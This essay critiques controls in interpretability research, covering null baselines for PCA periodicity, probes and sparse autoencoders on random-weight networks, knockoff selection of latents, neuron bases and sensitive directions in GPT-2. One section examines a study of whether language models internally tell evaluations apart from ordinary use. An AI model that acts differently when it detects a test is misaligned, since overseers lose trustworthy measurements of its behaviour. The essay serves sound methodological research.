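Suppose a researcher runs PCA on the residual stream of a model with rotary encodings, using many 128-token passages from a log file. In every passage, the fourth component repeats every 64 tokens. Smooth data alone could produce this period, since 2 × 128 / 4 = 64, and in a random walk the component would hold 3.8% of the variance. The pattern might also follow token position, or the log's entries might each be 64 tokens long. Changing the analysis or the input would give different results under each explanation.

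| Change | Smooth data without a cycle | Token position | Length of the log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse 256 tokens instead of 128 | Fourth component's period doubles to 128 | A 64-token wave remains | A 64-token wave remains |
| Start the analysis 16 tokens later in the same run | Wave restarts at the new edge | Wave stays at the same tokens | Wave stays at the same tokens |
| Insert 16 tokens before the passage | Wave still starts at the edge of the window | Wave stays at the same positions | Wave moves 16 tokens later with the text |
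| Shuffle the input tokens before running the model | Wave may stay if activations remain smooth | Wave stays | Wave vanishes |
| Predict the phase in a later block of tokens | Fails | Works | Works while entries keep their length |

Changing the window is the easiest test, and it would serve the same purpose as Elie's longer sequences. In the 256-token analysis, the researcher should look for the 64-token wave in all components, because a real wave may no longer be the fourth component.

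A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, suggests building a null by permuting the data and running PCA on each permuted set. As with the shuffled concepts in *PhysSAE*, this destroys the data's smoothness along with any cycle, so smooth data without a cycle would still score above the null. A better null consists of random series in which neighbouring tokens are as strongly correlated as in the real data and the correlation fades steadily with distance. The researcher can then compare the peak in the real data with the highest peak at any period in each random series. Randomising the phases of the data's Fourier transform, a common way to make such series, wouldn't work because it keeps the strength of every period, including the one under test.

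For the prediction test, the researcher can fit the period and phase on 512 tokens and predict the wave over the next 512. Holding out scattered tokens makes the test too easy, because their values can be interpolated from neighbouring tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark's check on numbers ending in 3 has this weakness, and any smooth curve would probably pass it. They fitted a helix with the single period 100 without those numbers and found that each one landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

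A long held-out block also lets you measure the period precisely. With common rotary settings (a base of 10,000 and heads with 128 dimensions), one pair of coordinates rotates fully every 62.8 tokens. If that rotation causes the pattern, a prediction based on a period of 64 will be out of phase by about 54 degrees after 512 tokens. If log entries of exactly 64 tokens cause it, the prediction will stay in phase.

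None of these tests shows that the model uses the wave. For that, the researcher needs two coordinates, x and y, that follow the wave a quarter of a cycle apart, and can rotate them by an angle φ while the model runs:

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

If the model uses the wave to time the end of each log entry, rotating it forward by a quarter turn should make the entry end 16 tokens early, and rotating it back by a quarter turn should make the entry end 16 tokens late. A suitable control is the same rotation in another plane where the activations vary as much. Removing the two coordinates would be a weaker test, because many things could make the model worse at ending entries, but few would shift the ending by 16 tokens in the predicted direction.

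## A probe that succeeds on an untrained network

Probes can succeed on untrained networks, even though researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that a model has learned something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares such results to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) point out in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* that a typical scan covers 130,000 voxels, or small blocks of tissue, so at least one false positive is almost certain. At a threshold of 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance. Discover Magazine reported that several of the salmon's active voxels formed a cluster inside its brain cavity.

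The activity in the salmon was noise, and correcting for the number of voxels removes it. But an untrained network computes a real function of its input, so its activations carry information about the text. A probe that reads this information will also succeed on new sentences, and no correction for multiple tests will remove the result.

The paper shows this with BERT, an early transformer from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences. This is probably because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, and each word's vector affects the average.

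The paper's review of earlier work describes similar problems with other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can look plausible even when the network's weights have been randomised. Searches for circuits, the small subnetworks that perform a task, have found several incompatible answers in random toy networks. Causal abstraction matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and a proof shows that existing versions can generally find a match in random networks too. Sparse autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable latents in random networks.

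### Testing against random-weight networks

The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. The analyst chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out text, and computes its value T_obs on the trained model. The analyst then randomises the model's weights, records new activations, trains a new probe and computes T again. Repeating this for B random networks gives T_1 to T_B. The analyst calculates the p-value with the permutation-test formula, using random networks in place of shuffles.

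The paper also reports effect sizes as Z but doesn't define it. The usual definition is

Z = (T_obs − mean of the T_b) / (standard deviation of the T_b)

Z can be large even when training makes little difference. If random networks average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a trained model with 82% accuracy has a Z of 20. The two-point difference in accuracy is at least as informative.

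The December 2025 version of the paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. The first task was classifying the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. With 20 networks, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the trained model beats all of them, so at that threshold the result means that, at each layer, at least one random network did at least as well. The effect size rose in later layers, so the lack of a significant difference may partly reflect the small number of networks.

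The second task was to predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. The probes seemed to succeed throughout the network when compared with always guessing the most common tag. But only the probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and their effect sizes were much smaller than before.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks after them. Probes on the embeddings alone beat random guessing with a Z of about 100, so the embeddings already held much of the model's apparent knowledge of geography. In the last layers, probes on the trained model beat probes on the versions with random blocks with a Z of about 25. The two Z values come from different layers and baselines, so they can't be compared directly.

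Random blocks may also be too weak a baseline. If they scramble information that the embeddings already contained, a late layer of the trained model can score higher just by preserving it. A comparison with the embeddings would show whether the trained blocks add anything. The paper reports an R² of 0.12 for the embeddings and 0.38 after the random blocks but calls the change a decrease, so its figures don't settle whether the random blocks lose information.

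Testing every layer raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. At the 0.05 significance level, a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would need at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each random network's best layer also accounts for the search over layers, and it works with only 20 random networks.

Another of the paper's null models randomly rotates the activations. It can't test a linear probe that the analyst retrains after the rotation, because the new probe can learn weights rotated to match and give the same answers.

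### Control tasks and selectivity

An older control changes the labels and leaves the network alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign words to 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a preposition. No model has a reason to learn these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

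selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers and has two recurrent layers. They also tested probes on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
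| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it can memorise random tags for most words. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably make the probe more selective.

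A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts part-of-speech tags only slightly more accurately than a probe on the untrained network. But it scores lower on random tags, which shows that individual words are harder to identify from that layer. It must therefore rely more on something other than word identity to predict the real tags. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the real tags might have concluded that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

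*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation and are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80% below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random tags. Activations that identify the word contain all a probe needs to look up its tag, so selectivity depends on how easily the probe can read word identity as well as on its capacity.

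*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more data or a more complicated rule to reach the same accuracy uses more bits. The paper finds that this measure doesn't require the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

Control labels can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might just detect position. One control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which kept the relation between position and success but broke any relation between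 activations and success within a position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Random directions, shuffled labels and random weights

A control can replace the probe, the labels or the model, and each replacement excludes a different explanation.

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random probe direction | Almost any direction separates the groups | A surface difference between the groups, such as length |
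| Shuffled labels | The probe fits noise | Any real difference between the groups, including a surface one |
| Random weights | The input and the architecture are enough | Surface differences that training makes easier to read, and whether the model uses the information |

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the first control while studying whether six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They computed a direction in each model from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented the task as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. They then tested whether the direction separated 100 real ChatGPT conversations from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUC was above 0.7 in each model's best layer, while random directions scored about 0.5 at every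 layer.

Random directions would average an AUC of 0.5 on any two datasets, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way, and reversing it turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4. The spread of the scores is more informative, but in a large space it can be small even when the datasets are very different. Suppose two groups of activations in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. The direction between the means separates the groups almost perfectly. Along a random direction, the means are typically only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16, apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.54 or 0.46. The random directions would score the same even if the groups differed only in prompt length.

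Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to rely on these differences because each of the 16 pairs matches on all three. The matching does prevent the probe from learning the differences between the test datasets directly. However, the probe's direction could still overlap with a direction for formal or exam-like wording, which would help it separate a benchmark from casual chat.

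One of the study's own results adds to this doubt. In Nemotron, the largest model, averaging the probe's scores over all tokens gave an AUC on MASK of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. The direction still separated the datasets, but it put MASK on the opposite side of ordinary chat from the two benchmarks used to calibrate it. A direction that tracked evaluation itself should put all three on the same side. A better test would rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests and vice versa, to see whether the score depends on the prompt's purpose or its style.

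Random directions were more useful when the same study tested whether the probe's score predicts how strongly a model's output shows awareness of being tested. The probe's strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models it was lower than the strongest one from random directions. The random directions had gone through the same search over layers, so their strongest correlation shows how large a value the search alone could produce.

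### Matching tokens on frequency, length and norm

If the groups differ in known ways, the analyst can build those differences into the control. In October 2026, He and colleagues did this for 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. They used probes to find when the rows of the unembedding matrix begin to reflect 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Each row is a direction in the residual stream that sets the score of one token.

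Animal nouns may be rarer or longer than other tokens, so a probe might pick them out without any information about meaning. He and colleagues therefore ran three controls. They trained a probe only on properties such as token frequency, length and row norm, replaced each category with random tokens matched on these properties, and shuffled labels only among tokens with similar properties.

The median accuracy of the real probes, averaged over members and non-members of a category, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. The probe on token properties did well on some categories early in training, but from step 512 onward its median was below that of the real probes. By then, 33 of the 35 categories had passed the 95th percentile of both the matched tokens and the shuffled labels, and by step 1,000 all had. This is good evidence that the rows had come to encode something about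 meaning beyond frequency, length and norm.

The probe could take a shortcut when a variant of a test word appeared in the training set. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens, and 37% of the category members in the test set had such a variant. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word in the same set, the final median fell only to 0.841. But the category for nouns of relation dropped to 0.500 at every checkpoint, so its earlier success had come entirely from these variants. The matched controls didn't reveal the shortcut because they usually gave variants of a word different labels. In a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang, with one random label for all variants of a word, the probe could have used the shortcut to score well, which would have revealed it.

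### What a tie with an untrained network means

The unembedding rows were a convenient case because they contain no information about meaning before training, whereas an untrained network's activations can contain a lot of information about the text. He and colleagues ran Pythia-6.9B on short stories in which one of two named people gives the other an object, and trained probes to tell whether the recipient was the first or second person named. On the untrained model, the probes were 92.8% accurate. Each story had a partner with the same tokens in a different order, so the probes couldn't succeed by counting tokens, and the random layers must also have preserved information about word order.

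The main objection to the random-weight test is that a tie with random networks doesn't show that the trained BERT ignores sentiment. A network's activations are a function of its input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. A random network can preserve nearly all of that information, and a flexible probe with enough data can then solve almost any task. The trained BERT might have a clear direction for sentiment that it uses constantly and still tie, because counting words like "terrible" works just as well on 1,000 sentences.

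A tie between the trained and untrained networks means that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model learned the property, but it leaves open whether the model did. Analysts can make the comparison more sensitive. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's second layer beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Zhang and Bowman had earlier found that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probes had less training data. An analyst could also test sentiment probes on phrases like "not terrible at all", where word counts give the wrong answer.

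Higher probe accuracy on the trained network than on random networks isn't conclusive either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison "a very low bar". Showing that BERT uses a sentiment direction would still require an intervention such as steering.

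## Readable features from random weights

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of latents. Researchers then have to work out what each latent responds to. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, so they usually get a language model to write and check the descriptions. Latents from a random-weight transformer can score about as well on these checks as latents from a trained one, so even when most of the descriptions are accurate, that doesn't show that the SAE has found concepts the model learned.

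### How automatic explanation scores work

A language model reads passages in which a latent fired strongly and writes a short description, such as "words about economic growth". A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The score measures how good these predictions are.

In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the latent's activation at every token. The research group EleutherAI points out that this test scores broad descriptions too highly. If a latent fires on "stop" only in some contexts, a judge that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. In detection scoring, which is cheaper, the judge only identifies which passages make the latent fire. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the latent fired on those tokens.

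Detection can also be too easy. Suppose one latent fires on every "bank" and another only on "bank" in the financial sense. The passages where the latents don't fire are chosen at random, so few contain the word, and the description "the word bank" would score nearly perfectly for both latents. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent represents anything more than a word.

A convincing description of a neuron also doesn't show that the model uses the concept described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident ones had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they were supposed to represent.

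### SAEs on random Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as at the start of training | Random, as at the start of training |
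| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many latents as the model had channels, with 32 latents active at once. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and judged descriptions for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE.

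In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. Heap and colleagues plotted these comparisons as curves and repeated them with several random seeds only for the smallest model, so they may have missed small differences. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

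The scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as channels and only four latents active at once. It reconstructed the activations far less accurately, but its explanation scores were similar.

Heap and colleagues first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which readers could take to mean that SAEs find meaning where none exists. The version published at ICLR in 2026 has a title about the metrics instead. In it, they claim that a high average explanation score doesn't show that the latents reflect interesting computation. They say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

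One measure did separate the models. For each latent, the researchers took the passages that activated it most and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed lower in the random models.

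Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description tended to be. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control had the highest entropy, and its latents fired on all sorts of tokens that no description fitted.

In the paper's examples, a latent from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic agencies, while latents from the random versions fired on "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Another latent from a random version fired on only the string "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model gave it an abstract description, nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

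### Why random networks give readable latents

Text is already sparse before a model processes it. Any given passage contains only a few of the words in the language, and a word like "serendipitous" is absent from nearly all of them. Suppose the input vector x is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the feature directions, and z contains their strengths, most of which are zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

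Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE that could find those entries in x can often find them in Wx too. The equation doesn't cover nonlinear layers, but Heap and colleagues saw similar structure persist through a small random network with a nonlinearity.

The residual stream probably also helps, because it can carry part of a token's embedding into later layers. Even a random embedding table gives "Stark" the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn to detect that token. The control removes this consistency along with all other information about the text, so its near-chance score mainly shows that the judge can't succeed on noise. The low entropy in the random models is better evidence that their latents mostly identify tokens.

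A random network may also create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. The network had apparently made the noise easier to describe sparsely. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in a transformer.

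Under both explanations, a random model should be a harder baseline to beat when the concepts of interest are closely tied to particular words. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the way words are.

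### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another way to test SAEs is to keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides how strongly each latent fires, and its decoder contains the direction that each latent adds when the SAE rebuilds the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
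- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads a random direction, and training adjusts only its firing threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The table gives averages over three training runs for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at once. The probing column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing column measures whether a researcher can change one fact without changing others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language Parisians speak should remain French.

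| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract says the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Those two baseline scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines comes close to the trained SAE on every measure.

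The paper also compares trained SAEs with frozen ones at a second layer of Gemma and at one layer of Llama 3 8B, making 30 comparisons per measure. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30. They were significantly better in 21 of the probing comparisons and 20 of the editing ones, and the other 19 showed no significant difference. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good.

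Some of the ties in editing may mean the edits failed for every SAE. The score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still be trained to have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random dictionary has practically no chance of containing a vector within 0.8 of a given feature, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 could still be useful. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still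 allows a cosine of 0.31, the variance explained fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

The explanation scores are harder to dismiss. The judge was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 70%, although each only applied a threshold to the activation along a random direction. The SAEs' inputs came from a trained model, so passages whose activations align strongly with a random direction may well have something in common. However, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early test of automatic explanations, found that learned features were easier to describe than random directions or single neurons. This advantage seemed to remain without the learned bias that silences weak activations.

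Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They built vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four popular types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with mostly the wrong dictionary. The synthetic data may be harder than real activations, because 20 active features share 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs in the table use about 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions.

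### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

When a researcher searches thousands of latents for those that relate to sentiment, the Bonferroni correction can be too strict, because it limits the probability of even one false positive. A common alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method for choosing among many correlated variables. He took an SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, ran the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

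The next step is to make a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each latent:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UCᵀ, where CCᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

X contains the latents' activations with their means subtracted, Σ is their covariance matrix, and U is random Gaussian noise. S is a diagonal matrix that controls how much each copy differs from its original. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy has the same correlations with the other latents as its original does. The code makes the copies without using the sentiment labels, so the copies can't contain any information about sentiment that the originals lack.

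Originals and copies then compete. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Each latent's score is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents have W above t. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

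(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the chosen false discovery rate. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 latents can have had scores of −0.158 or below.

A latent counts as "real" here if it helps to predict the sentiment label even when the other 511 latents are known. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't show that the latent causes anything the model does. But the paper goes too far in calling the other 75% noise or spurious correlations, because a rejected latent might track grammar, duplicate another sentiment latent or have an effect too weak for the test to detect. The paper also interprets strongly negative scores as signs of misleading latents, although the method relies on chance producing some negative scores.

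The 10% rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 latents could be false. The rate also depends on the copies having the right distribution. The formula assumes that the latents are normally distributed, but SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A simulation with made-up labels and equally sparse latents would show whether the error rate stays near 10%.

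Knockoffs can't show that training produced the latents. Enkhbayar didn't run the method on a random-weight model, but it would probably find "real" latents there too, just as sentiment probes succeeded on random BERT networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### What remains of the case for SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues call their paper a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, because such a network still passes information about words from layer to layer. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that every readable feature was learned.

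Trained models also do better than random ones on some tests that can't be passed just by detecting words. They have latents that fire on many different tokens for a common reason, and removing a latent can worsen particular predictions, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found. These results support claims about specific latents, but good reconstruction and a good average explanation score still don't show that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

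A researcher can test a latent's description by comparing it with a plain list of the tokens the latent fires on. If the list predicts new activations equally well, the more abstract description isn't justified. The test passages should include the same words in contexts where the latent doesn't fire, such as "bank" in a passage about rivers for a latent described as financial.

### Neurons instead of latents

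Some researchers think SAEs are unnecessary because the model's own neurons, the hidden units of its feed-forward blocks, are interpretable enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Using neurons avoids the risk that a learned dictionary adds structure of its own, but descriptions of the neurons still need controls.

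In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), a study of neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text.

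The study's random-direction baselines are useful for testing whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions in the same trained model. But they keep the trained weights, so unlike Heap and colleagues' random models, they can't show how much of the interpretability would exist without training. The 95% figure also has the same weakness as other detection scores, because when a neuron responds to a single word, the text that activates it is easy to tell apart from random text.

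The researchers got a better result when they tested the neurons' effect on the model. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. A random-weight model couldn't pass this test just by carrying input words forward, because its predictions are already so poor that removing a neuron does little damage.

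*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so larger models were sparser only in relative terms.

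In the reply, inneratom-ai also tested another explanation for neurons that seem to respond to only a few kinds of token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which tokens each expert receives, so a neuron may look selective because its expert gets only a narrow range of tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Nobody has yet run this check on that model.

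## Sensitive directions that a better baseline weakened

Interventions have given the strongest evidence in most of the cases so far, but they need a matched baseline, such as a random perturbation of the same size. In 2024, a finding about GPT-2 weakened within months when one of its authors helped build a better random direction for comparison.

### Pushing the stream and measuring the output

As in steering, the experiment adds a vector to an activation h. The usual measure of the change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

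KL = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Pᵢ is the probability of token i as the next token before the push, and Qᵢ is its probability afterwards. The KL divergence is zero if the push changes nothing. If the probability was split evenly between two tokens and the push makes the split 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51.

In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran this experiment at an early layer of GPT-2 small to test a theory about superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. So many directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also slightly activates others, and a model that computes with these features must suppress this noise. Under this theory, small pushes should have almost no effect (an "activation plateau"). A push along a feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner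 than a random push, because a random push is spread over thousands of features.

Both predictions seemed to hold. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real activation towards a random vector, GPT-2's output barely changed for the first 40 degrees, but it changed at once when they started from a random vector instead. To approximate feature directions, they pushed towards the activation from an unrelated text, since two texts should differ in only a few hundred features. These pushes changed the output sooner than pushes towards random vectors.

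### What the random direction failed to match

The simplest random direction is isotropic, meaning that all directions are equally likely. Pushing an activation in such a direction moves it mostly along dimensions where real activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 is much less sensitive to this kind of push. Heimersheim and Mendel knew this, so they drew each random vector r from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. But they then pushed the original activation h along r − h, the direction from h to r.

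The direction r − h contains −h, so pushing along it removes the original activation h as well as adding r. Suppose that h and r, measured from their common mean, are perpendicular and equally long. Then r − h has a cosine of 0.71 with both r and −h, so half of the squared length of the push comes from removing h.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built directions that leave out h by taking the difference between two random vectors, or between two real activations a₁ and a₂ from other texts. They called these differences mixtures. In the random mixture, the means cancel and the covariance keeps its shape.

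| Direction | Formula | Follows the activations' covariance | Contains −h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Random unit vector | No | No |
| Towards a random vector | r − h | Yes | Yes |
| Towards a real activation | a − h | Yes | Yes |
| Random mixture | r₁ − r₂ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | a₁ − a₂ | Yes | No |

On about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, directions containing −h changed the predictions more than the mixtures did. Pushing towards a real activation still had more effect than pushing towards a random vector, but the real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the interim report that these baseline effects may largely explain the report's result on sensitive directions.

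It is less clear how −h produced the difference, since both of the original directions contained it. The endpoint of the push may matter. A long enough push towards a real activation turns h into that activation, and GPT-2 then predicts the next word of a different text. A push towards a random vector, or along either mixture, ends at a point that probably no text produces. The first experiment may therefore have measured how GPT-2 moves from one real state to another, rather than how sensitive it is to features.

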